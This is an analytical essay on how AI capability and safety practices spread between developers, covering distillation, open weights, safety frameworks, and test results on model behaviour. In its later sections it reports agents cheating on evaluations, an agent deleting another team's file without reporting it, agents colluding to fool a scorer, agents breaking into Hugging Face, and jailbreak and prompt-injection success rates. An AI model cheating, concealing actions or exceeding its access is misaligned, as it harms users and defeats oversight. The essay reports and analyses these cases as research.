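How much a developer loses by delaying 14 or 90 days depends on how quickly its competitors can catch up. Some of their progress would happen whatever the leader did. The rest is *diffusion*, the spread of an advance from the developer that had it first. Only diffusion counts for or against the leader in the break-even condition. Capability usually spreads further than safeguards do, for reasons that depend on how the advance reaches competitors.

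### Papers and proof that something works

Competitors can learn a method from a published paper without having to find out for themselves which ideas work, but they still need chips, data and engineers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might keep up. Even if its researchers understood a rival's new method on the day of release, they would still have to start a training run lasting perhaps three months, while the leader kept advancing. The leading companies also read the academic literature and can copy ideas from poorer competitors, so publication helps both sides.

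Competitors can learn a lot just from seeing that something works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one company makes a breakthrough, others realise they can do it too and try to reproduce it. Its example from biology is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of the design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. It scored about 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the computing power. The team had not copied the details of AlphaFold 2, because Google DeepMind published them on the same day that the academics published their own.

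A competitor can learn a method, or learn that it works, without adopting the developer's safeguards. Even if the developer describes those safeguards in the same paper, the competitor can use the method and ignore them.

### Released weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its full capability without training anything. The developer may keep the training data and methods private, but people who download the model can study and retrain it.

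Some safeguards come with a downloaded model. If the developer trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, the downloaded copy will refuse too, at least until someone retrains it. The download doesn't include safeguards that run on the developer's own servers, such as filters, monitoring and the ability to close a customer's account.

Capability gains that reach competitors matter more as open-weight models improve. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, researchers tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in October 2026. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A company that sells access to a model can watch for this kind of use and block it, but nobody can when the model runs on an attacker's own computers.

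### Distillation

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can also use it by collecting answers from a rival's service, without having the rival's weights.

Distillation passes on narrow skills more easily than broad ability. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, with smaller models distilled from it. On a set of mathematics problems, R1 scored 97 percent, the largest of these models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94 percent, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 84 percent. On a set of hard science questions, the smallest scored only 34 percent, compared with 72 percent for R1. Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts.

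Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a company approach the leaders' general capability with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Distillation also requires surprisingly little data, as about 4 billion tokens (word fragments that models process) were enough to distil R1. But a company that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and to build the practice tasks for it.

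Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that models built by distillation are unlikely to keep the original safeguards. The competitors it describes mostly wanted answers about coding, reasoning and using software tools. The safeguards would likely be lost because those answers would contain few refusals of dangerous requests and reveal little about the filters and monitoring around the original model.

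A competitor may add restrictions of its own. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy censors, probably to train DeepSeek's models to avoid those subjects. So distillation can produce a model with many restrictions but little protection against catastrophic misuse.

### Staff and theft

Researchers who change employers take knowledge that papers often leave out, including which experiments failed, but they can't legitimately take code, data or chips. Epoch AI notes that researchers move from rich companies to poorer ones, such as France's Mistral, and from universities and smaller companies to leading ones. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

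The leading AI developers may be attracting less talent. The Next Web (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, with most of the fall in the past year. If more of these scholars work for companies elsewhere, those companies will depend less on copying the leaders.

Job changes are probably the route most likely to spread safety along with capability, because safety researchers change jobs too. But knowing how to run a careful test helps only if the researcher's new employer is willing to pay for the test and act on the result.

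Theft can spread capability that a developer has never released. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring, as if they had downloaded published weights, while someone who steals research notes learns methods. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Mahmood grouped distillation with espionage as ways of stealing American AI, though distillation uses only a model's answers and espionage may obtain the model itself. It is especially hard to know how much capability has spread through theft, because victims may not notice it or may keep it quiet.

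### The human-feedback case

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, began partly as safety research. People compare a model's answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they will prefer. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI because he saw it as a first step towards harder alignment techniques, such as having AI systems help people judge work they can't judge alone. He and his colleagues published the method in 2017. OpenAI had applied it to language models by 2019 and used it in products by 2022, including ChatGPT, which came out that November.

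In an Alignment Forum post a few months later, Christiano (2023) argued that the research on RLHF had been worthwhile. He thought it had so far made little difference to AI companies' income, that training on examples of good answers would have achieved nearly as much, and that someone else would have developed RLHF before long. He also argued that researchers needed a working version to study how it fails. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI, including on early language models, had brought powerful AI closer by a matter of days.

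Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In his view, ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Apart from Anthropic, whose staff were largely the same people, no company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in the meantime, which counted against the idea that others would soon have done so.

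Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a convenient chatbot that anyone could try. People had not realised how good language models had become, and he expected them to find out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks.

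Much of their disagreement was about what companies would have used instead of RLHF. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users in February 2023. Another commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, the best available substitute made a much worse product. But this was one chatbot, and its training history was uncertain.

RLHF has since become a standard way to make models useful, which weakens the claim that it mattered little commercially. Its wide use doesn't show how soon others would have invented it. The method can train a model towards almost any preference, so a competitor can use it to reward helpfulness and popularity without giving much weight to caution.

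By 2026, competitors could also take training feedback from a rival's model. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, in effect using it as the reward model. These grades can replace many human judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released early versions of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full model on 17 December. These were the first of what are now called reasoning models. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning but did not publish the details of its method.

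DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released early versions of o1, and published the model's weights and a description of its training. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of its speculative figure for o1. The four months probably understate the lag, since OpenAI must have had o1 working for some time before announcing it.

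Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's approach to reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement. If this is true, the most valuable thing OpenAI passed on may have been the news that reasoning models worked. DeepSeek also contributed its own ideas, including a more efficient form of reinforcement learning, so R1 was not simply a copy.

R1's release spread the technique much further than o1's had, because anyone could download the model or follow DeepSeek's description. Several Chinese companies then released open-weight models too, including Baidu, which gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

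Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that by July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The ranking exaggerates their popularity, since most people who use Claude, for example, don't go through OpenRouter. But it shows that many customers will accept a somewhat weaker model if it is cheap.

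The leaders have also sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on this index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Competitors that learned to build reasoning models therefore had to keep improving quickly just to stay the same distance behind.

### Which safety research passes on capability

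Some safety research, unlike RLHF, does not change the model itself. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines four kinds of research on which countries such as the United States and China might work together. It considers whether each could advance capability, expose secrets or give a partner a chance to commit sabotage. Verification methods and shared protocols looked less risky than infrastructure and evaluation methods.

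Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or the resources behind it. A technique for proving how much computing power a training run used, for example, does not improve the resulting model. But some mathematical verification methods could reveal properties of a system that its developers did not know about, and inspectors might learn about the chips and security in a data centre.

Protocols mostly put existing knowledge into an agreed form. If companies adopt a common definition of an AI incident and a standard way to report one, they can learn from each other's failures without learning how to train a better model.

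Infrastructure is harder to restrict to safety research because people can use the same software or computing cluster for capability research. Bucknall and colleagues think the extra help to capability research may be small, given how much infrastructure already exists.

Evaluations can pass on capability in a less obvious way. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to find ways to get its best performance. One such technique was to tell models to "think step by step", which greatly improved their results on many tasks. Some developers now include that phrase in the standing instructions for their reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous capability also lets anyone who wants that capability measure their progress.

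The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. An incident-reporting standard for AI would be similarly easy to share. Bucknall and colleagues base their ratings on judgment, and nobody has measured how much capability competitors gain from each kind of research.

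### How far behind competitors are

Estimates of competitors' lag depend on which models people compare and which tests they use. Epoch AI produced most of the recent estimates. FutureSearch reports the result of a US government evaluation, and *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private.

| Comparison | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
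| Open-weight models on a broad index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models in visual and spatial reasoning, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models on a broad index since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in a US government evaluation | 8 months | FutureSearch |
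| Open models on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open models on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The four-month estimate uses a generous definition of catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the world's leading model had not been significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the data. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If catching up required a higher estimated score, the average lag would be six months.

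On the index, open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. The frontier advances 14 points a year, so it takes about seven months to gain 8 points. Seven months is closer to the stricter estimate.

The true lag may be even longer, partly because the leaders keep some models private. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers put more effort into raising scores on public ones. But the figures for open-weight models can exaggerate how far behind Chinese companies are, because some, including Alibaba, keep their strongest models closed.

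Open-weight models do not seem to be catching up with the leading models. They trailed by about three months on average from January 2023 to October 2025, by Epoch AI's generous definition, and by four months in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. A shortage of chips is one likely reason open-weight models remain behind. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the United States and China is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, mainly because of export controls and China's difficulty in making enough chips.

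These estimates say little about how soon OpenAI or Google, which are closer behind, could match an advance by Anthropic.

With a lag of several months, the global ratio can rise at first and fall later. In the six-developer example, it would rise from 0.32 to 0.337 while only developer A had its advance, then fall to 0.294 once all five rivals had the whole capability gain but only a tenth of the safety gain.

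### What developers reported about distillation in 2026

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Any protection a developer gets from being ahead may therefore start to weaken the day it releases a model.

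Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a warning from the White House in April. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic told two US senators in June that people linked to Alibaba had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks.

On 8 September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese developers' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

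Anthropic's own estimates had grown by then. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. It attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days, about 80 times the total for the campaign it had described in February. Better detection could explain part of the increase.

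China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory. A spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). That description is accurate, but it doesn't address the allegation that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic has its own reasons to emphasise distillation. It supports export controls on chips, and it argues that people would be less likely to see Chinese progress as evidence against those controls if they knew how much of it came from American models. Its claims about who was responsible rest largely on account and network data that outsiders can't examine.

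Even if every number is right, a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much a competitor's model improved. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests a figure of about 10,000 tokens per exchange, in which case MiniMax's exchanges might total 100 billion tokens. He thinks this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. That doesn't mean MiniMax owes most of its progress to Claude, and EconoTimes points out that none of the disclosures measures distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole.

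### Copying or independent discovery

Anthropic's attempt to block distillation may provide better evidence. In October, the company said early results showed its new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation was driving its competitors' progress, they should fall further behind as they train new models without that data. The gap should widen most in coding and software tool use, which they had targeted most heavily.

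This test will take time, and other factors could affect the result. Raschka's estimate of a 93-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro dates from early December, but Moonshot may have collected its training data before October. Competitors can also switch to models from other companies. If the difference in computing power grows in the meantime, Chinese models could fall behind for that reason alone.

A controlled experiment would be more informative about distillation. Researchers could train the same starting model twice with equal computing power, once with a rival model's answers and once without, and compare the results on private tests. Repeating this with models of several sizes would show whether the benefit of the rival's answers shrinks as the model being trained approaches the frontier.

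The best evidence of whether ideas spread between companies would be dated research records. If a company was already running promising experiments on reasoning models before OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, o1 may have sped up that work but did not start it. If the company moved people and chips to the problem only after the announcement, much of its progress was diffusion, even if it worked out every detail itself. Companies are unlikely to release these records voluntarily, but a trusted auditor could inspect them. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest developing audits that could verify whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset.

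Models' writing provides weaker clues about whose outputs they were trained on. Analysts have looked for words and phrases that particular models overuse, and one comparison suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek. Two models can also resemble each other because both learned from web pages containing text from a third.

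Independent discovery would be clearest if competitors matched a capability that its developer had neither released nor mentioned. Claude Mythos Preview doesn't meet that condition because Anthropic publicly described its capabilities, even though it withheld the model from general release.

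## How far safety practices follow

If 80 percent of developer A's capability gain reaches its rivals in the six-developer example, at least about 23 percent of its safety gain must also reach them to keep the global ratio from falling. Anthropic expected its safeguards to spread when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It hoped to start a "race to the top", in which AI companies have reasons to strengthen their safeguards. Similar policies might then become voluntary industry standards and eventually shape the law.

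Safety can spread as written policies, technical methods, or better model behaviour. Other companies took up the idea of a written policy within months, and some have since adopted similar methods. But models from different companies still behave very differently in safety tests.

### Policies, filters and laws

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later policies came from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic. By December 2025, twelve companies had such policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Nine of the twelve policies define dangerous levels of capability, and all twelve describe safeguards for models in use.

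Some technical methods have spread too. In May 2025, Anthropic began protecting its strongest models with classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers, and block those that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic reports that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons.

OpenAI uses such classifiers. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes a test in which SecureBio asked several versions of the model for help with evading biosecurity screening. Every version with full safeguards refused. An early version with the classifiers switched off rarely refused, so most of the protection came from the classifiers rather than the model. SecureBio reported this on 30 October 2026, and about a week later OpenAI supplied updated versions, including one that refused every request.

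Governments have made written frameworks partly mandatory. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. These rules leave developers a lot of freedom to choose their thresholds, so a company can meet them with a much weaker framework than Anthropic's.

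### Influence or coincidence

Anthropic says its policy encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards. Anthropic was the first to try the idea, which is consistent with that claim, but METR had introduced it in 2023. OpenAI might have taken the idea directly from METR, or reached it through its own worries about the same risks.

Anthropic's influence is even harder to isolate after May 2024, when sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. Four more joined later. Google DeepMind published its framework the same month as the summit, and the nine newer policies all came afterwards. Anthropic may have influenced the Seoul commitments too, but if so, its example spread further only with governments' help.

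Mistral and Z.ai were among the original sixteen companies to make safety promises in Seoul, but two years later the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still urging both to publish a full safety framework. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. That suggests legal requirements were part of the reason.

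The classifiers are somewhat better evidence of influence, because they are a specific technique rather than a general idea. But OpenAI had its own reason to want them. It had already warned that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Companies whose models become dangerous at about the same time may well adopt the same obvious precaution.

OpenAI has also given a reason for supporting regulation that is unrelated to a competitor's example. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed four California bills for the company, covering independent safety assessments, AI auditors, young people's use of chatbots and the screening of gene-synthesis orders. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and Lehane says it reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. That may not be the real reason,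 but it is plausible, since the change came weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Weaker promises have spread in much the same way as the frameworks did. Anthropic added a broad exception for competitors' behaviour in October 2024, and by April 2025 Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had added provisions about competitors to their own policies. The Future of Life Institute finds that all four have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Anyone who credits Anthropic's example with the frameworks should consider blaming it for the exceptions, because the evidence is about equally thin in both cases.

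Dated company records could settle some of this, as they could for reasoning models. A burdensome practice that one company invented and competitors soon adopted, without any law or joint pledge requiring it, would also be useful evidence. The frameworks do not fit this description, and the classifiers fit it only partly.

### The AI Safety Index

If companies were racing to the top, those with the weakest practices should be improving. For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute had seven AI researchers and governance experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Each expert graded against absolute standards and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their scores. The table includes the overall grades and the grades for two of the six areas.

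| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | F |
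| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F |

Of the eight companies graded in both seasons, only Meta raised its grade. Four got lower grades and three stayed the same. Anthropic's C+ is more than two points above Mistral's F on a scale where an A is worth four.

Most companies did better on frameworks than on existential safety, where six of the nine got an F. That category covers their strategies for preventing extreme outcomes, their technical safety research, and how they monitor and control their own systems. For example, xAI, which develops Grok and is now part of SpaceX, got a D for its published framework, which includes numerical thresholds. But the institute found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

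The index is an imperfect measure of how safe these companies are. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those gives credit for answering the institute's survey. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it, which may partly explain their low grades. Another indicator gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use this year, which might explain some of the lower grades. I trust the large gap between the top and bottom companies more than the small changes since the winter.

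Regulation has not closed that gap. The European Union regulates AI more than most places do, yet Mistral, its leading AI company, came last.

### How models behave in tests

Gray Swan tests the models themselves rather than company policies. Its test of cheating covers 20 models. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

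Cheating on small tasks can be an early sign of more serious misbehavior. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously elsewhere. In the Hugging Face incident, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool an automatic scorer.

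Cheating rates ran from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0 percent, could be partly luck. Its lead over Grok 4.7, which cheated in 50.9 percent, is too large for luck to explain.

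Cheating rates also differ widely among models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 percent of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5. Google DeepMind's safety framework covers both Google generations equally, so it can't explain the difference between them. The newer models cheated less in both comparisons, so each company may have learned to fix its own training. Google might also have learned from its competitors, but we can't tell from the scores.

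The leader also changes from test to test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. According to InternetUA, it had a 2.3 percent chance of falling for at least one of 15 different attacks. Google's models were weaker against requests for help with biological weapons. According to Gray Swan, a single attempt got past Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards 6.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.9 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

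Attackers can try more than once, which makes these last two percentages more serious than they look. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 72 percent chance of getting through at least once with Gemini 4 Neon and a 44 percent chance with GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can close a suspicious account. Still, two companies that both have safeguards against biological weapons can offer quite different levels of protection.

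Government testers have found cheating even by models from the companies with the best grades. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in a set of cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules. Those tests included older models such as GPT-5.4, so they don't contradict the low rates Gray Swan found for the newest ones.

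Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which creates a possible conflict of interest when an OpenAI model comes first. Kolter hopes the tracker will encourage a race to the top, but it launched only in December 2026 and hasn't had time to do so.

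### Safeguards on open-weight models

The global safety-to-capability ratio would suffer most if safety practices failed to spread to developers of open-weight models, because these developers follow the frontier closely in capability and cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of several models from DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions from an attacker. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but anyone can download the model and repeat the test.

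More recent results point the same way. The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's cheating test cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent of runs. The chance that at least one of 15 different prompt-injection attacks would succeed was 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nvidia is American and has published a safety framework, so neither Chinese origin nor the lack of a written policy can fully explain these results.

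Nobody has measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag in safety the way Raschka measured its 93-day lag in capability, but its prompt injection result is far worse than the best closed models' results. This is roughly the pattern that makes the global ratio fall in the six-developer example.

Developers can make the safeguards in a model's weights harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of some small models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such material, over ten times more than models with existing safeguards could withstand. The models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. A developer also has to choose this method before training, and no one who downloads the model can add it for everyone else afterwards.

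### What makes a practice cheap to copy

A company can publish a safety policy without changing any of its models. METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies suggests that even within these policies, easier commitments are more common. All twelve companies describe some form of accountability and say they will update their policies. Only eight set conditions for halting development, which could put a company behind its competitors. Only seven say they will try to bring out a model's full capabilities when testing it, which takes skilled work and may produce an unwelcome result.

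Classifiers cost more than a document but are still fairly easy to adopt. A company can add them to a finished model, and they block a narrow range of requests that few paying customers make. Anthropic found that it could introduce its own classifiers at a reasonable cost. Classifiers are much less useful to a company that gives away its model's weights, because the download doesn't include them.

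Good behaviour is the hardest to copy because it isn't a separate component that a competitor can add. A company that wants its agents to stop cheating has to find the flaws in its own training tasks, which are usually secret, and it may have to repeat the work for every new model. A competitor that reads a paper about how another company did this still has most of the work to do.

However, customers can make an expensive practice worthwhile. A business does not want an agent that deletes its files or obeys instructions hidden in an email, so developers have a commercial reason to fix both problems. Refusing to help with biological weapons will win them fewer customers than fixing these problems. If this is right, measured behaviour should improve fastest where failures hurt paying customers, whether or not a careful company sets an example.

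The effect on the global ratio depends partly on which safety practices rivals copy. Suppose A's 1.5 units of new safety consist of 0.2 from a written policy, 0.5 from classifiers and 0.8 from better-behaved models. All five rivals copy the policy, none copies the behaviour, and 80 percent of A's capability gain spreads. If one rival also copies the classifiers, the global ratio falls from 0.32 to 0.317, but if two do, it rises to 0.325. If the rivals' written policies change nothing in practice, at least four of the five must copy the classifiers for the ratio to rise.

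### The White House Accord

Governments can also ask several companies to adopt a practice together. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a US government institute, now called CAISI, test their models before release. Three more companies made similar agreements with the Trump administration in May 2026, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. xAI had done little to follow its competitors' example, but it adopted this practice 21 months after Anthropic and OpenAI did.

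The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, goes further. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the participants. They promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that they also agreed to protect against models gaining unintended access to computer systems, and that Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

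The Accord is voluntary, although Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* mentions that federal legislation may follow. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the six companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

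Safety teams and board committees are easy to copy, and a company can set them up without making any model safer. Outside auditors could matter more, because the Future of Life Institute found that existing frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits and do not make clear who can stop a release. But an auditor the company chooses and pays may hesitate to criticise it. One of the California bills that OpenAI endorsed in September would set independence requirements for AI auditors, which might help. The January standards will matter most if they include results a model has to achieve, such as a maximum rate of cheating, as well as procedures a company has to follow.

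The Accord also leaves out many of the companies with the weakest practices. Of the five lowest-ranked companies in the AI Safety Index, only xAI signed. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and neither did Amazon, which released the leading American open-weight model two months later. The mandatory federal rules that OpenAI wants would have a similar gap. Lehane would apply them to a handful of well-resourced frontier companies and exempt developers nowhere near the frontier, but also predicts that open models will increasingly approach today's frontier. Such rules could improve every leading developer's ratio without covering the models that reach the same capabilities a few months later.

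## How competitors react to a lead or to restraint

A developer can change what its rivals do even if they copy nothing from it. When it pulls ahead, they may speed up or slow down in response. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for example, argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the six-developer example, the rivals' reaction alone could decide whether the global ratio rose or fell. Nobody has measured these reactions at real AI companies, so most of what people believe about them comes from mathematical models.

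### How a lead protects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the simplest models, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and the team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity* towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

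When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable one always wins. Its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, the second team has 0.6, and the enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is then 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. It values the leader's success half as much as its own, so a 20 percent chance of succeeding itself is worth no more to it than a 40 percent chance that the leader succeeds, and it lets the leader win. If the lead were 0.1, the leader's safety would drop to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 80 percent.

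In this model, the leader's progress makes the world safer because a longer lead lets it take more precautions. A rival that catches up by copying makes the world less safe. This fits the argument that a careful company can use a lead to be more cautious, but the leader in the model is no more conscientious than its rivals and takes precautions only because its lead allows it to.

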